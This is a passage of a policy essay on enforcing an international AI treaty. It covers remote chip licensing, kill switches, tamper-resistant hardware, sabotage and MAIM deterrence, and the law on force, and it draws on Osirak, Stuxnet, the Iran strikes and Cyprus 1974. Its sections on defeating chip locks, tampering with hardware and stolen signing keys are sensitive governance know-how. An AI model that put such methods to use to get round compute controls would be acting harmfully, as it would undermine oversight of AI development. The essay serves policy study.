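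The scheme relies on expiry because a stop signal would be easy to defeat. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. Expiry works even if nobody knows where the chip is. If a government hides 10,000 chips and claims they were lost in transit, the key-holders can stop licensing them, and the chips will stop working when their current licences expire.

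The length of the licence determines how fast the penalty takes effect. With monthly licences, a violator that had just renewed the licences for 10,000 H100 chips could finish ten three-day training runs at the MIRI draft's limit before the chips stopped. With daily licences, it could finish only about a third of one run. But a cluster of 100,000 chips would pass the limit in seven hours, so the coalition would do better to license a fixed number of operations and allow fewer operations per chip in large clusters. Very short licences could also halt lawful work if a connection broke. Petrie suggests that licences last for days and that operators have a backup channel, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device.

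### Three signatures or five

Suppose five states hold keys and one is accused of a breach. The accused state will always sign for its own chips, so the outcome depends on the other four.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that switch the accused off | Signatures it needs from others to keep running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Impossible while it holds a key | None |
| Three | Three of the other four | Two |
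| Five | Any one of the other four | Four |

A member without a key is in a similar position, except that it cannot sign for itself. Under the three-signature rule, its chips are switched off if three of the five key-holders refuse to sign. If all five must sign, one refusal is enough. In general, if renewal needs k signatures out of n, n − k + 1 refusals will block it.

The two rules also differ in how much coercion they allow. Under the three-signature rule, a state that wants to disable a rival's chips must refuse to sign and persuade or threaten two others into refusing. If all five must sign, it can disable the chips by refusing alone. A guilty state trying to keep its chips running would have to win over two other governments under the three-signature rule and four under the five-signature rule.

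In an invented example, each of the other four states has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to sign after a real breach, and a 5 per cent chance of refusing at any monthly renewal because of an unrelated quarrel. If they decide independently, the three-signature rule disables a guilty state's chips 82 per cent of the time and an innocent state's about once in 2,000 renewals. Requiring all five to sign looks tolerable for a single decision but is unworkable for monthly renewals. A guilty state would almost never keep its chips running, but an innocent one would have a 19 per cent chance of losing the use of its chips each month and a 91 per cent chance of losing it at least once in a year.

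Three allied key-holders could switch off either of the other two under the three-signature rule, and could also license each other's forbidden projects.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring every key-holder to approve a change to the rules built into the chips, but only a majority to extend the existing rules for another period. One government could then block new restrictions but could not shut down all the chips. They warn that some states might secretly sign an extension of the old rules for themselves after agreeing to stricter ones. To prevent this, they suggest keeping each state's key in a device that numbers every signature, so that the key cannot be used to approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

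Another option is to let a signature from any one of several major states keep a chip running. This would prevent rivals from disabling the chips of any state that holds a key, but it would also let that state keep its chips running after breaching the agreement.

### Kill switches and data centres abroad

Scher and colleagues discuss multi-party licences and two alternatives in their notes on withdrawal from the MIRI draft. The draft adopts none of the three.

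The first alternative is a mutual kill switch. American and Chinese officials would agree to install devices in monitored clusters that let either government permanently disable the other's chips. This would be much harsher than a lapsed licence, which the key-holders can reverse by signing again. At the H100 price cited earlier, destroying 10,000 chips by mistake would waste over $300 million, whereas idling them costs about half a million dollars a day. Permanent destruction is also hard to reconcile with the rule that countermeasures should be reversible, so the Parties would need to consent to it in the treaty.

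A kill switch that waits for a command has the weakness that Petrie and colleagues identify in any stop signal. One that activates when contact is lost could destroy a country's chips because of a cut cable. The design by Petrie and colleagues can destroy a chip by blowing microscopic fuses, but only when someone tampers with its enclosure. They keep that mechanism separate from the rest of the system so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

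The second alternative is to put important data centres in third countries, where the host or the coalition could confiscate or destroy them. The host could also cut the power within minutes, which would work even on chips without locks. But the host might come under pressure from both sides, and an owner that expected a penalty could copy its trained models home first, leaving the coalition with only the hardware. Governments would probably also refuse to run their most secret military systems abroad, and those are the systems their rivals would most want to be able to stop.

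### How ready the technology is

The components for disabling chips remotely are more mature than the complete system. Chips already check digital signatures when they start up, and the circuits in Petrie's design are small. Ten thousand of them, at about 40,000 transistors each, would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of an H100. But his paper presents a design and reports no tests of a working chip. He expects new hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the hardware already in use to take longer.

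Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious version. A second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and can enforce rules that governments update, such as a limit on training. In an April 2025 report commissioned by a British government research agency, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was feasible but expected early versions to be less secure. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed licensing by several parties as an open research question. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include licensing in their plan for a worldwide "pause button" but concede that the mechanisms that require hardware changes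 are the least ready to deploy.

Legislators have focused on locating chips rather than disabling them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of enactment, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Manufacturers would have to report suspected diversion, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill had still not become law late that year, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia had meanwhile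 said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology.

A chip can check its location by contacting a trusted server. The delay in the exchange shows roughly how far the chip is from the server, usually precisely enough to identify the country. If the chip also locks itself when it can't confirm an allowed location, whoever runs the servers can disable it remotely by not responding. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that chips accept location checks from servers belonging to several states.

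### Old chips, tampering and stolen keys

No licensing scheme covers the chips that companies have already sold without locks. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, locked chips would provide half of the total computing power after ten months and about 94 per cent after forty. But the old chips would still exist, and 10,000 of them are enough for the hidden cluster on the military base.

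An update to firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, could add a licence requirement to some existing chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using such updates to require periodic authorisation, since chips such as the H100 already have some of the necessary security features. It does not claim that this would be perfectly secure. An owner who plans to cheat can decline the update, so inspectors would have to confirm that each declared cluster had installed it.

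New chips without locks are a related problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states where all the latest chips are made. Those states could then make locks compulsory. A state outside the group could still make weaker chips without locks, as China does, and the threat of a lapsed licence would weaken as that production grew.

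The main defence against tampering is to build thousands of security circuits into the chip, each controlling part of the computation. An attacker who disables one gains almost nothing, and cutting out the rest risks damaging the parts of the chip that do useful work. Petrie designed this mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars. He treats stopping a government that has the chips in its possession as a more ambitious goal, since the government may know of flaws in the encryption or have helped to make the chips.

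Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices to find altered ones. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a chance above 99.9 per cent if 10,000 were compromised. Sampling would not reveal a weakness in the approved design, which every device would share, so Aarne and Petrie recommend that rival states review the design together or build overlapping parts of it.

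Stolen keys would let a thief issue unlimited licences. Requiring several signatures makes this harder, because the thief would need three or five keys instead of one. Petrie would also store keys in specialised secure hardware and use different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys is important because his design fixes the public keys in the circuit, so chips already in use would keep accepting the thief's licences. Someone could also disable the chips permanently by destroying the keys, so Petrie wants encrypted backups in several places. If all five signatures are required, permanently losing one state's key would have the same effect.

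### Hospitals and unrelated quarrels

A lapsed licence disables the chips in a hospital's diagnostic system as well as those in a weapons laboratory. Each chip can carry its own identity number, so the coalition could reduce the harm by licensing chips individually and continuing to renew the licences of those that serve hospitals. But the violator's government might then take over the hospitals' chips for its own project.

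Petrie and colleagues would deal with this by guaranteeing a baseline of chip functions that no government can withdraw. A chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster with a slow outside connection, or run specific programs the authorities had approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest lighter rules for chips that run finished systems in critical services, as long as those chips cannot do research and development. A hospital could then keep using an approved model on hardware that could not train a new one. But they consider such a baseline very hard to build into early versions. The authorities also could not reliably correct it later, so an approved model that turned out to be dangerous would remain available.

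The key-holders may be tempted to use the switch in a trade dispute or to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie want the agreement to restrict its use to genuine threats to international security, with protections in national law. Their technical safeguard is to require several states to agree before anyone can disable a chip. This works poorly in a small group, because if three states hold keys and two must sign, any two can threaten the third. A baseline would limit the damage by keeping everyday systems working, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that major powers would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

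Locks would also restrain the states that keep the agreement. If one state secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, the others could not quickly unlock theirs in response, and the violator might be able to block any rule change by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because each side could respond at once if the other defected. Licensing chips in countries that buy them from the coalition avoids much of this problem, because the coalition would not have to lock its own.

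## Sabotage and military force

Remote locks can't stop a government that makes its own chips or that stockpiled chips before anyone added locks. If sanctions fail as well, the other Parties must either tolerate the project or try to wreck it, which several proposals allow as a last resort.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, brought the idea to a wide audience in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The MIRI draft later gave its Parties a right to take Protective Actions.

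Other proposals start from national rivalry. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the paper's author, Jacob Stokes, discusses physical infiltration and cyberattack, and describes missiles and bombs as the most dangerous option. TechRadar's headline overstates the paper's recommendation, which is only to hold an exercise.

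### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, each great power refrains from trying to dominate its rivals through AI because it expects them to sabotage the attempt. The paper argues that this situation already exists because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. MAIM requires no treaty, although a coalition could use the same threat to enforce one.

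On this reasoning, a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a reason to sabotage the project, because both possible outcomes threaten its survival. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone may die. The rival can foresee the sabotage, so it gains little by starting the project.

Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the targets could include power supplies as well as chips. The milder options matter because a government whose only option was a physical strike would probably not act.

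The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If either superpower attacked first, it could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. But nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, whereas a state practising MAIM must act on intelligence that may be wrong, before the project has hurt anyone.

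The sabotage also has to work every time. If a government starts five projects and sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one survives. Dumbacher (2025) questions the nuclear comparison for another reason in *The Path of Most Resistance*. She expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations that were not weapons of physical destruction.

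### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that this is a problem with AI because it improves gradually, and no obvious event separates an ordinary commercial system from a bid for dominance. CNAS similarly warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable".

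Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. They said states could focus on attempts to hand AI research over to AI systems, which might then improve themselves very fast. This is a better line than superintelligence because a project would cross it earlier. But companies automate research gradually too, so rivals could still disagree about when a project had crossed it. A treaty limit such as 10^24 FLOP would be clearer, even if it was a poor measure of danger.

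Rivals must also be able to see the project. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals might miss a breakthrough that needed little hardware, or might mistake harmless work for a dangerous project. Barnett and Scher (2025), both of MIRI, write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a project's security has to be strong enough to keep its models from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage it. They think projects are probably easy to see and sabotage while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

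Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that moving a large data centre deep underground would take years, giving rivals time to notice and respond. That is plausible for a giant cluster, though less so for the 10,000 chips on the military base. Rivals would also have to attack earlier, when there would be less evidence of what the site was for.

Cyber sabotage may become less reliable as AI improves. General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A state with such a model could attack its rivals' data centres, but it could also find and repair weaknesses in its own. The leading project might therefore become hardest to sabotage at the point when its rivals fear it most.

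A saboteur that stays hidden is less likely to face retaliation, but the target may blame a software fault and carry on. If the saboteur reveals itself, the target learns that the threat is real, but also whom to retaliate against.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate into war. Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures. In a world that relies on threats of sabotage, they rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, which is lower than in an open race. They rate both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt, but concede that it would be difficult to bring about. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose reducing the danger of escalation by making its steps clear in advance and building large data centres far from cities.

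Whether a strike makes the government that orders it safer depends heavily on how long the damage lasts. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from a rival's project and a 10 per cent chance that a strike would lead to nuclear war, and considers the two disasters equally bad. A strike that ended the project for good would lower the government's total risk. If the rival would rebuild, so that the strike only cut the risk of catastrophe from the project to 15 per cent, the total risk would rise, because the strike would add 10 points of risk and remove only 5.

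### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter requires member states to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force", a passage that Carayannis and Draper (2022) quote in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*. The two main exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence. A state may also consent to foreign forces acting on its territory.

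The Council's power is the broader of the two. Under Article 39 it may find a "threat to the peace", and under Article 42 it may then authorise force if other measures would be inadequate. It does not have to wait for an attack, so it could lawfully approve the destruction of a data centre that had harmed nobody. However, a permanent member would veto action against its own project, and probably against an ally's.

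Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read these words literally, while many others accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite an 1837 incident in which British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American waters because it was supplying rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a high-level panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted self-defence against imminent attacks but said that states should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

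Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. A government that could stop a project by letting its chip licences lapse would have trouble showing that bombing it was necessary.

The ban covers threats as well as attacks. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a particular use of force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to use it would be an unlawful threat. This is a problem for MAIM, which works by making rivals expect sabotage. A government would probably violate the Charter just by announcing that it would bomb any data centre that crossed a certain line, unless it limited the threat to cases in which it could lawfully strike.

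Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, compares an operation's scale and effects with those of a physical attack to determine whether it is a use of force. An operation that burned down a power station would be one. Quietly spoiling a training run might not be, though it could still violate the target's sovereignty. An injured Party might try to justify the sabotage as a countermeasure, but it would first have to ask the violator to comply, which would help the violator find the sabotage.

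### Whether building superintelligence is an armed attack

Building a dangerous system is not in itself an armed attack. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force and held that even arming rebels in another country does not qualify. States have acquired nuclear weapons without giving their neighbours a legal right to attack them.

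The case for a strike therefore depends on imminence. In 2012 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed judging imminence by several factors, including the probability and likely scale of the attack and whether there would be another chance to stop it. Britain's Attorney General endorsed these factors in 2017. The last factor would help a state that feared a rival's superintelligence, because once the rival had a decisive military advantage there might be no later chance. But the factors help to decide when a state may respond to an expected attack, and the state would still need evidence that somebody is going to attack.

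| Situation | Grounds for force without the violator's consent |
| --- | --- |
| A state exceeds a compute limit but shows no plan to attack | Security Council authorisation only |
| A state is close to superintelligence, and a rival has strong evidence that it will use the system to disarm its enemies | Self-defence is arguable if the attack is imminent and nothing else would stop it |
| A state is about to lose control of a system | Self-defence fits badly, because nobody is planning an attack |
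| A state directs an AI system to destroy another country's power grid | Self-defence, if the damage is comparable to a military attack |

MIRI worries most about the danger in the third row, which is also the one the law fits worst. If a neighbour's reactor were about to melt down through negligence, other states could demand action and go to the Security Council, but self-defence would not clearly allow them to bomb the plant. Nor could they rely on the general plea of necessity, because it cannot excuse aggression.

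*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (October 2026), published on the law and policy blog Future of Citizenship, asks how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. If no state is behind the system, the nearest precedent is force against armed groups abroad. The United States and several other governments claim a right to use force when the host state is unwilling or unable to stop such a group, but many states reject this doctrine. Even where it is accepted, the system would have to carry out, or be about to carry out, something comparable to an armed attack.

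Recent practice has strained the Charter rules. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor. After American bombers struck Iran in June 2025, the United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel to end the threat from Iran's nuclear programme. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, which criticises the American attack on Iran in 2026, describes a pattern of treating the ban on force as optional. If other governments come to accept such strikes, the law could become more permissive towards attacks on data centres. For now, many lawyers dispute the legality of the acts a state would cite as precedent.

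### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult technical route. One former Iraqi scientist said, perhaps with some exaggeration, that the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon, and inspectors dismantled most of the programme only after Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War.

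The raid may still have delayed an Iraqi bomb, since nobody knows what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor. But it led Iraq to replace a reactor that foreign technicians and inspectors visited with hidden facilities that neither they nor Israeli bombers could find.

Another Israeli raid, in eastern Syria in September 2007, had a better outcome. It destroyed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Syria depended on help from North Korea and had few specialists of its own. Israel also did not acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate.

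Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, was a test of covert sabotage as an alternative. Later reporting attributed it to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant while hiding the cause from the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines. American officials told *The New York Times* that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but outside experts doubted this, and Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising. Jon Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the operation was very demanding and did only limited, temporary damage. The main argument for trying covert sabotage first is that Iran did not respond with open war.

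In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the occasions from 1941 to 2000 on which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to do either when the two had fought before, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will be more willing to strike an enemy than a friend for the same breach, and a treaty rule meant to treat all members alike would have to counter that tendency.

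Their companion study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examined whether attacks on nuclear facilities slowed the spread of weapons. Some attacks delayed the target's programme, but success depended on factors such as whether the attacker could find and destroy the facilities that mattered. There were few cases, and governments presumably chose targets they thought they could destroy, so these results may overstate how well force would work against a well-hidden project.

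### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. On 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Isfahan and the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. A ceasefire followed two days later. Iranian officials counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

American officials disagreed about how far the bombing had set Iran back. President Trump said the bombers had "obliterated" the sites. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, estimated a delay of only a few months. In early July the Pentagon estimated the delay at up to two years. Rafael Grossi of the IAEA thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. These estimates partly measured different things, because a government can lose its main plants but keep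 enough material and machines to start again on a smaller scale.

Because of the attacks, the IAEA also lost most of its knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. Iran had announced a new enrichment site the day before the attacks began, and inspectors had not examined it before the bombing started. The IAEA withdrew its last inspectors in early July. Some later returned to undamaged sites but could not enter the bombed ones, so the agency lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

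The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The American operation, Epic Fury, was much broader than the strikes of 2025. The Center for International Policy describes attacks on political leaders and extensive military infrastructure, and the death of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The war had aims besides the nuclear programme, so it doesn't prove that the first strikes failed. But the damage done in 2025 did not settle the dispute for even nine months.

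On the first day, missiles hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 people, according to *Apologies to Caligula*, a hostile opinion column in Common Dreams. The column reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime through indiscriminate attacks. It also cites a Bloomberg investigation that blamed outdated intelligence and excessive reliance on AI-assisted targeting as planners rushed to identify about 1,000 targets. A coalition trying to hit a data centre before a training run ended would be under similar pressure and would also be choosing buildings from incomplete information.

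### What a strike would do to an AI project

A large data centre is easier to find and damage than Fordow because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling and usually stands above ground. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon Web Services data centres during the 2026 war and disabled some American military systems. The same buildings may also serve banks and hospitals, which makes a strike more harmful and harder to justify. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime choices about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians in war. Building the largest training clusters away from towns and keeping essential public services out of them would reduce that danger, but would also make the clusters more tempting targets.

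A country can replace chips that a strike destroys. In the table's example, a country has 100 units of computing power, and a strike destroys 90 of them. Its computing power had been doubling every ten months, the growth rate that Petrie cites for Nvidia's installed chips. The middle column assumes that new chips keep arriving as planned, and the last column assumes that sanctions also stop 90 per cent of them.

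| Months after the strike | No strike | Strike alone | Strike and sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 200 | 110 | 20 |
| 20 | 400 | 310 | 40 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 1,510 | 160 |

After a strike alone, the country regains its original computing power in a little over nine months, and after 40 months it has only 6 per cent less than it would have had without the strike. With sanctions added, it stays about 33 months behind. A strike is therefore far more useful to a coalition that controls the supply of chips. Against a state that makes most of its own chips, the attacker would also have to hit the chip factories or keep bombing new data centres, which would make a wider war much more likely.

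The government could also give its surviving chips to a single project. If the leading laboratory had used a fifth of the country's computing power before the strike, it would have expected to have 40 units after ten months without the strike. If the government gave it nine tenths of the 110 units available by then, it would have 99. A strike intended to delay the project could therefore more than double its computing power. With methods improving threefold each year, the rate cited earlier, the project would also need only a ninth as much computing power after two years, although having fewer chips for experiments might slow its research.

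The trained model is even harder to destroy. Iran's enriched uranium is a physical stock that inspectors could measure if they got in, and each kilogram they found would reduce the amount unaccounted for. A model can be copied any number of times, so inspectors who found one copy still wouldn't know how many others existed. The methods used to train it are also in researchers' heads and notes. Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Iran still knew how to enrich uranium afterward.

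Timing therefore matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Destroying the cluster before a training run ends can prevent the model from being completed, although an operator with copies of the partly trained model saved elsewhere could resume on other chips. After the run ends, a strike would only limit how many copies the government could run and how quickly it could train a successor.

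## Limiting a right or duty to intervene

A state that strikes before a training run ends does so when it knows least about what the chips are doing. A treaty that allows such early action risks two errors. A state may act without good cause, for example by bombing a harmless building or using a real breach as a pretext for something else. States may also fail to act when they should, such as when every Party thinks a project is dangerous but each waits for another to stop it. Many safeguards against the first error make the second more likely.

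### Rights and duties

A right to intervene lets a state act but does not require it to. The states most likely to use the right are those with other reasons to attack the target, and the right gives them a legal argument for doing so. A duty also binds reluctant states, which could overcome the free-riding described earlier but could also pull a state into another state's war. Britain, for example, entered the First World War partly because of an 1839 treaty that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality.

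A duty also gives governments a motive to deny the facts that would trigger it. The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges its parties to prevent genocide. During the killings in Rwanda in 1994, a US Defense Department paper warned that a finding of genocide could commit the government to "do something", and American spokespeople avoided the word for weeks. Council members might likewise dispute the evidence of a breach if finding one would oblige them to go to war. Even NATO's mutual-defence clause obliges each ally only to take "such action as it deems necessary".

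Article XII of the MIRI draft creates a right, since a Party "may undertake" Protective Actions. Article I comes closest to creating a duty. Under it, each Party assists, or at least does not impede, reasonable measures against development in states outside the agreement. A country between the attacker and the target might therefore have to open its airspace. If the strike proved unlawful, the target could blame that country too, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression can cover a state that lets another state attack from its territory.

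MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives a reason to make intervention a duty, not just a right. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one against Nazi Germany, and argues that some actors cannot be deterred because they expect superintelligence to bring them unlimited wealth and power. The coalition would have to defeat their projects, so a right to intervene would be worthless if nobody used it. But the essay also describes a scenario in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. The hesitant government would be unlikely to sign an agreement that obliged it to fight.

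### Article XII clause by clause

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that agreements of this kind often leave the use of force implicit. They make it explicit because they think a clear threat deters violators better, and because a written right can include limits against misuse.

The right applies once there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of one of six articles. Unauthorised development beyond the training limits automatically counts as having that aim. For other breaches, such as an idle cluster of chips or a forbidden line of research, the attacking Party has to infer the aim, and nobody else has to agree with the inference. A Party also does not need the Executive Council's approval.

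Protective Actions "should be used as a last resort", after measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Parties need not follow this order in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A large hidden cluster can finish a forbidden run within days, so almost any live training run would qualify as time-sensitive, and the Party that wants to strike decides for itself whether one does.

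Actions must also be necessary and proportionate, but this familiar test is weak when the feared harm is extinction, because two honest governments could look at the same satellite image and disagree about what is necessary. In the earlier example, a mistaken airstrike did four times as much harm as missing a real project, so the coalition had to be 80 per cent sure of guilt. A government that shared the expectation of catastrophe in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) might instead consider a missed project 100 times worse than a mistaken strike, and it would strike even if it thought there was only about a 1 per cent chance of guilt. The threshold would rise again if the government feared that a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war.

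The limits on purpose are stronger. A Party may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change, taking territory, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims. The draft prohibits annexation and permanent occupation but does not limit temporary occupation. It gives examples of permitted means, from cyber sabotage to military attacks on hardware, but does not restrict Parties to them. Parties must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, because they forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, even if the mission requires the attack.

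When the attack starts, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement that explains the protective purpose, identifies the targets and sets out the conditions for stopping. It does not have to publish its evidence, so other governments could check whether it kept to its stated targets but not whether it had good reason to choose them.

An action must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides the threat has abated. If the United States or China were the attacker, it could probably use its veto over the technical body to block the certification that would end its own campaign.

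Other Parties must not respond to "measured" Protective Actions with reprisals or sanctions. This could prevent a limited strike from growing into a war, but the target has to decide whether the strike on its territory met the conditions. If it decides that the strike did not, it will feel free to retaliate, and the attacker will treat the retaliation as a further breach.

Finally, the Executive Council reviews each action and may respond if it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. Here too, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's version of the treaty, has a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority, so the other fourteen governments could outvote the attacker. That council must also report each review to a conference of all the Parties.

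Neither version provides for compensation. A strike based on credible but false evidence might comply with Article XII, and the innocent state would then have no claim under the treaty for its ruined building.

### Cyprus in 1974

Turkey's intervention in Cyprus shows what can happen when each guarantor of an agreement may act alone. Under the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed the independence of the Republic of Cyprus and the basic articles of its constitution. The three had to consult each other if there was a breach. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to "take action" solely to restore the situation the treaty created.

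The treaty does not specify whether that action could be military. Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, cites Stephen Xydis, a scholar who interviewed the Greek negotiators. They told him that Turkey had wanted the word "military" and Greece had objected that the UN Charter forbade it. The two governments settled on wording that each could interpret in its own way.

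On 15 July 1974, Cyprus's National Guard, directed by Greek officers, overthrew President Makarios, according to the United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*. The Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London two days later to ask Britain to act with him. Britain declined, and Turkey landed troops on 20 July without consulting Greece as the treaty required. Kareklas counts this against Turkey, but Greece's military government had organised the coup, so Turkey would have been consulting the violator. An AI treaty that required its two leading members to consult each other before intervening would have the same problem if one of them was the suspected violator.

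The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 353 (1974)* that day, demanding an end to foreign military intervention. But on 29 July the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe described Turkey's landing as the exercise of a treaty right.

The coup government had already collapsed when Turkey began a second operation on 14 August, during peace talks in Geneva. The Greek and Greek Cypriot side had asked for another 36 hours to consider proposals for a separate Turkish Cypriot zone, according to T-Vine, a community newspaper. The UN Security Council deplored the renewed fighting in *Security Council resolution 357 (1974)*, and two days later recorded its "formal disapproval of the unilateral military actions" against Cyprus. Council of Europe members no longer defended Turkey's action as the exercise of a treaty right.

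Turkish forces took more than a third of Cyprus and are still there. The treaty allows action only to restore the 1960 order and forbids partition, but Turkey's action ended in partition. The MIRI draft's ban on permanent occupation might not have prevented this, since an occupier can stay for fifty years without calling its presence permanent.

Cyprus also shows the error of failing to act. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 1976 that Britain had had a legal right, a moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene. It added, "She did not intervene for reasons which the government refuses to give." A British operation limited to reversing the coup would have weakened Turkey's case for acting alone.

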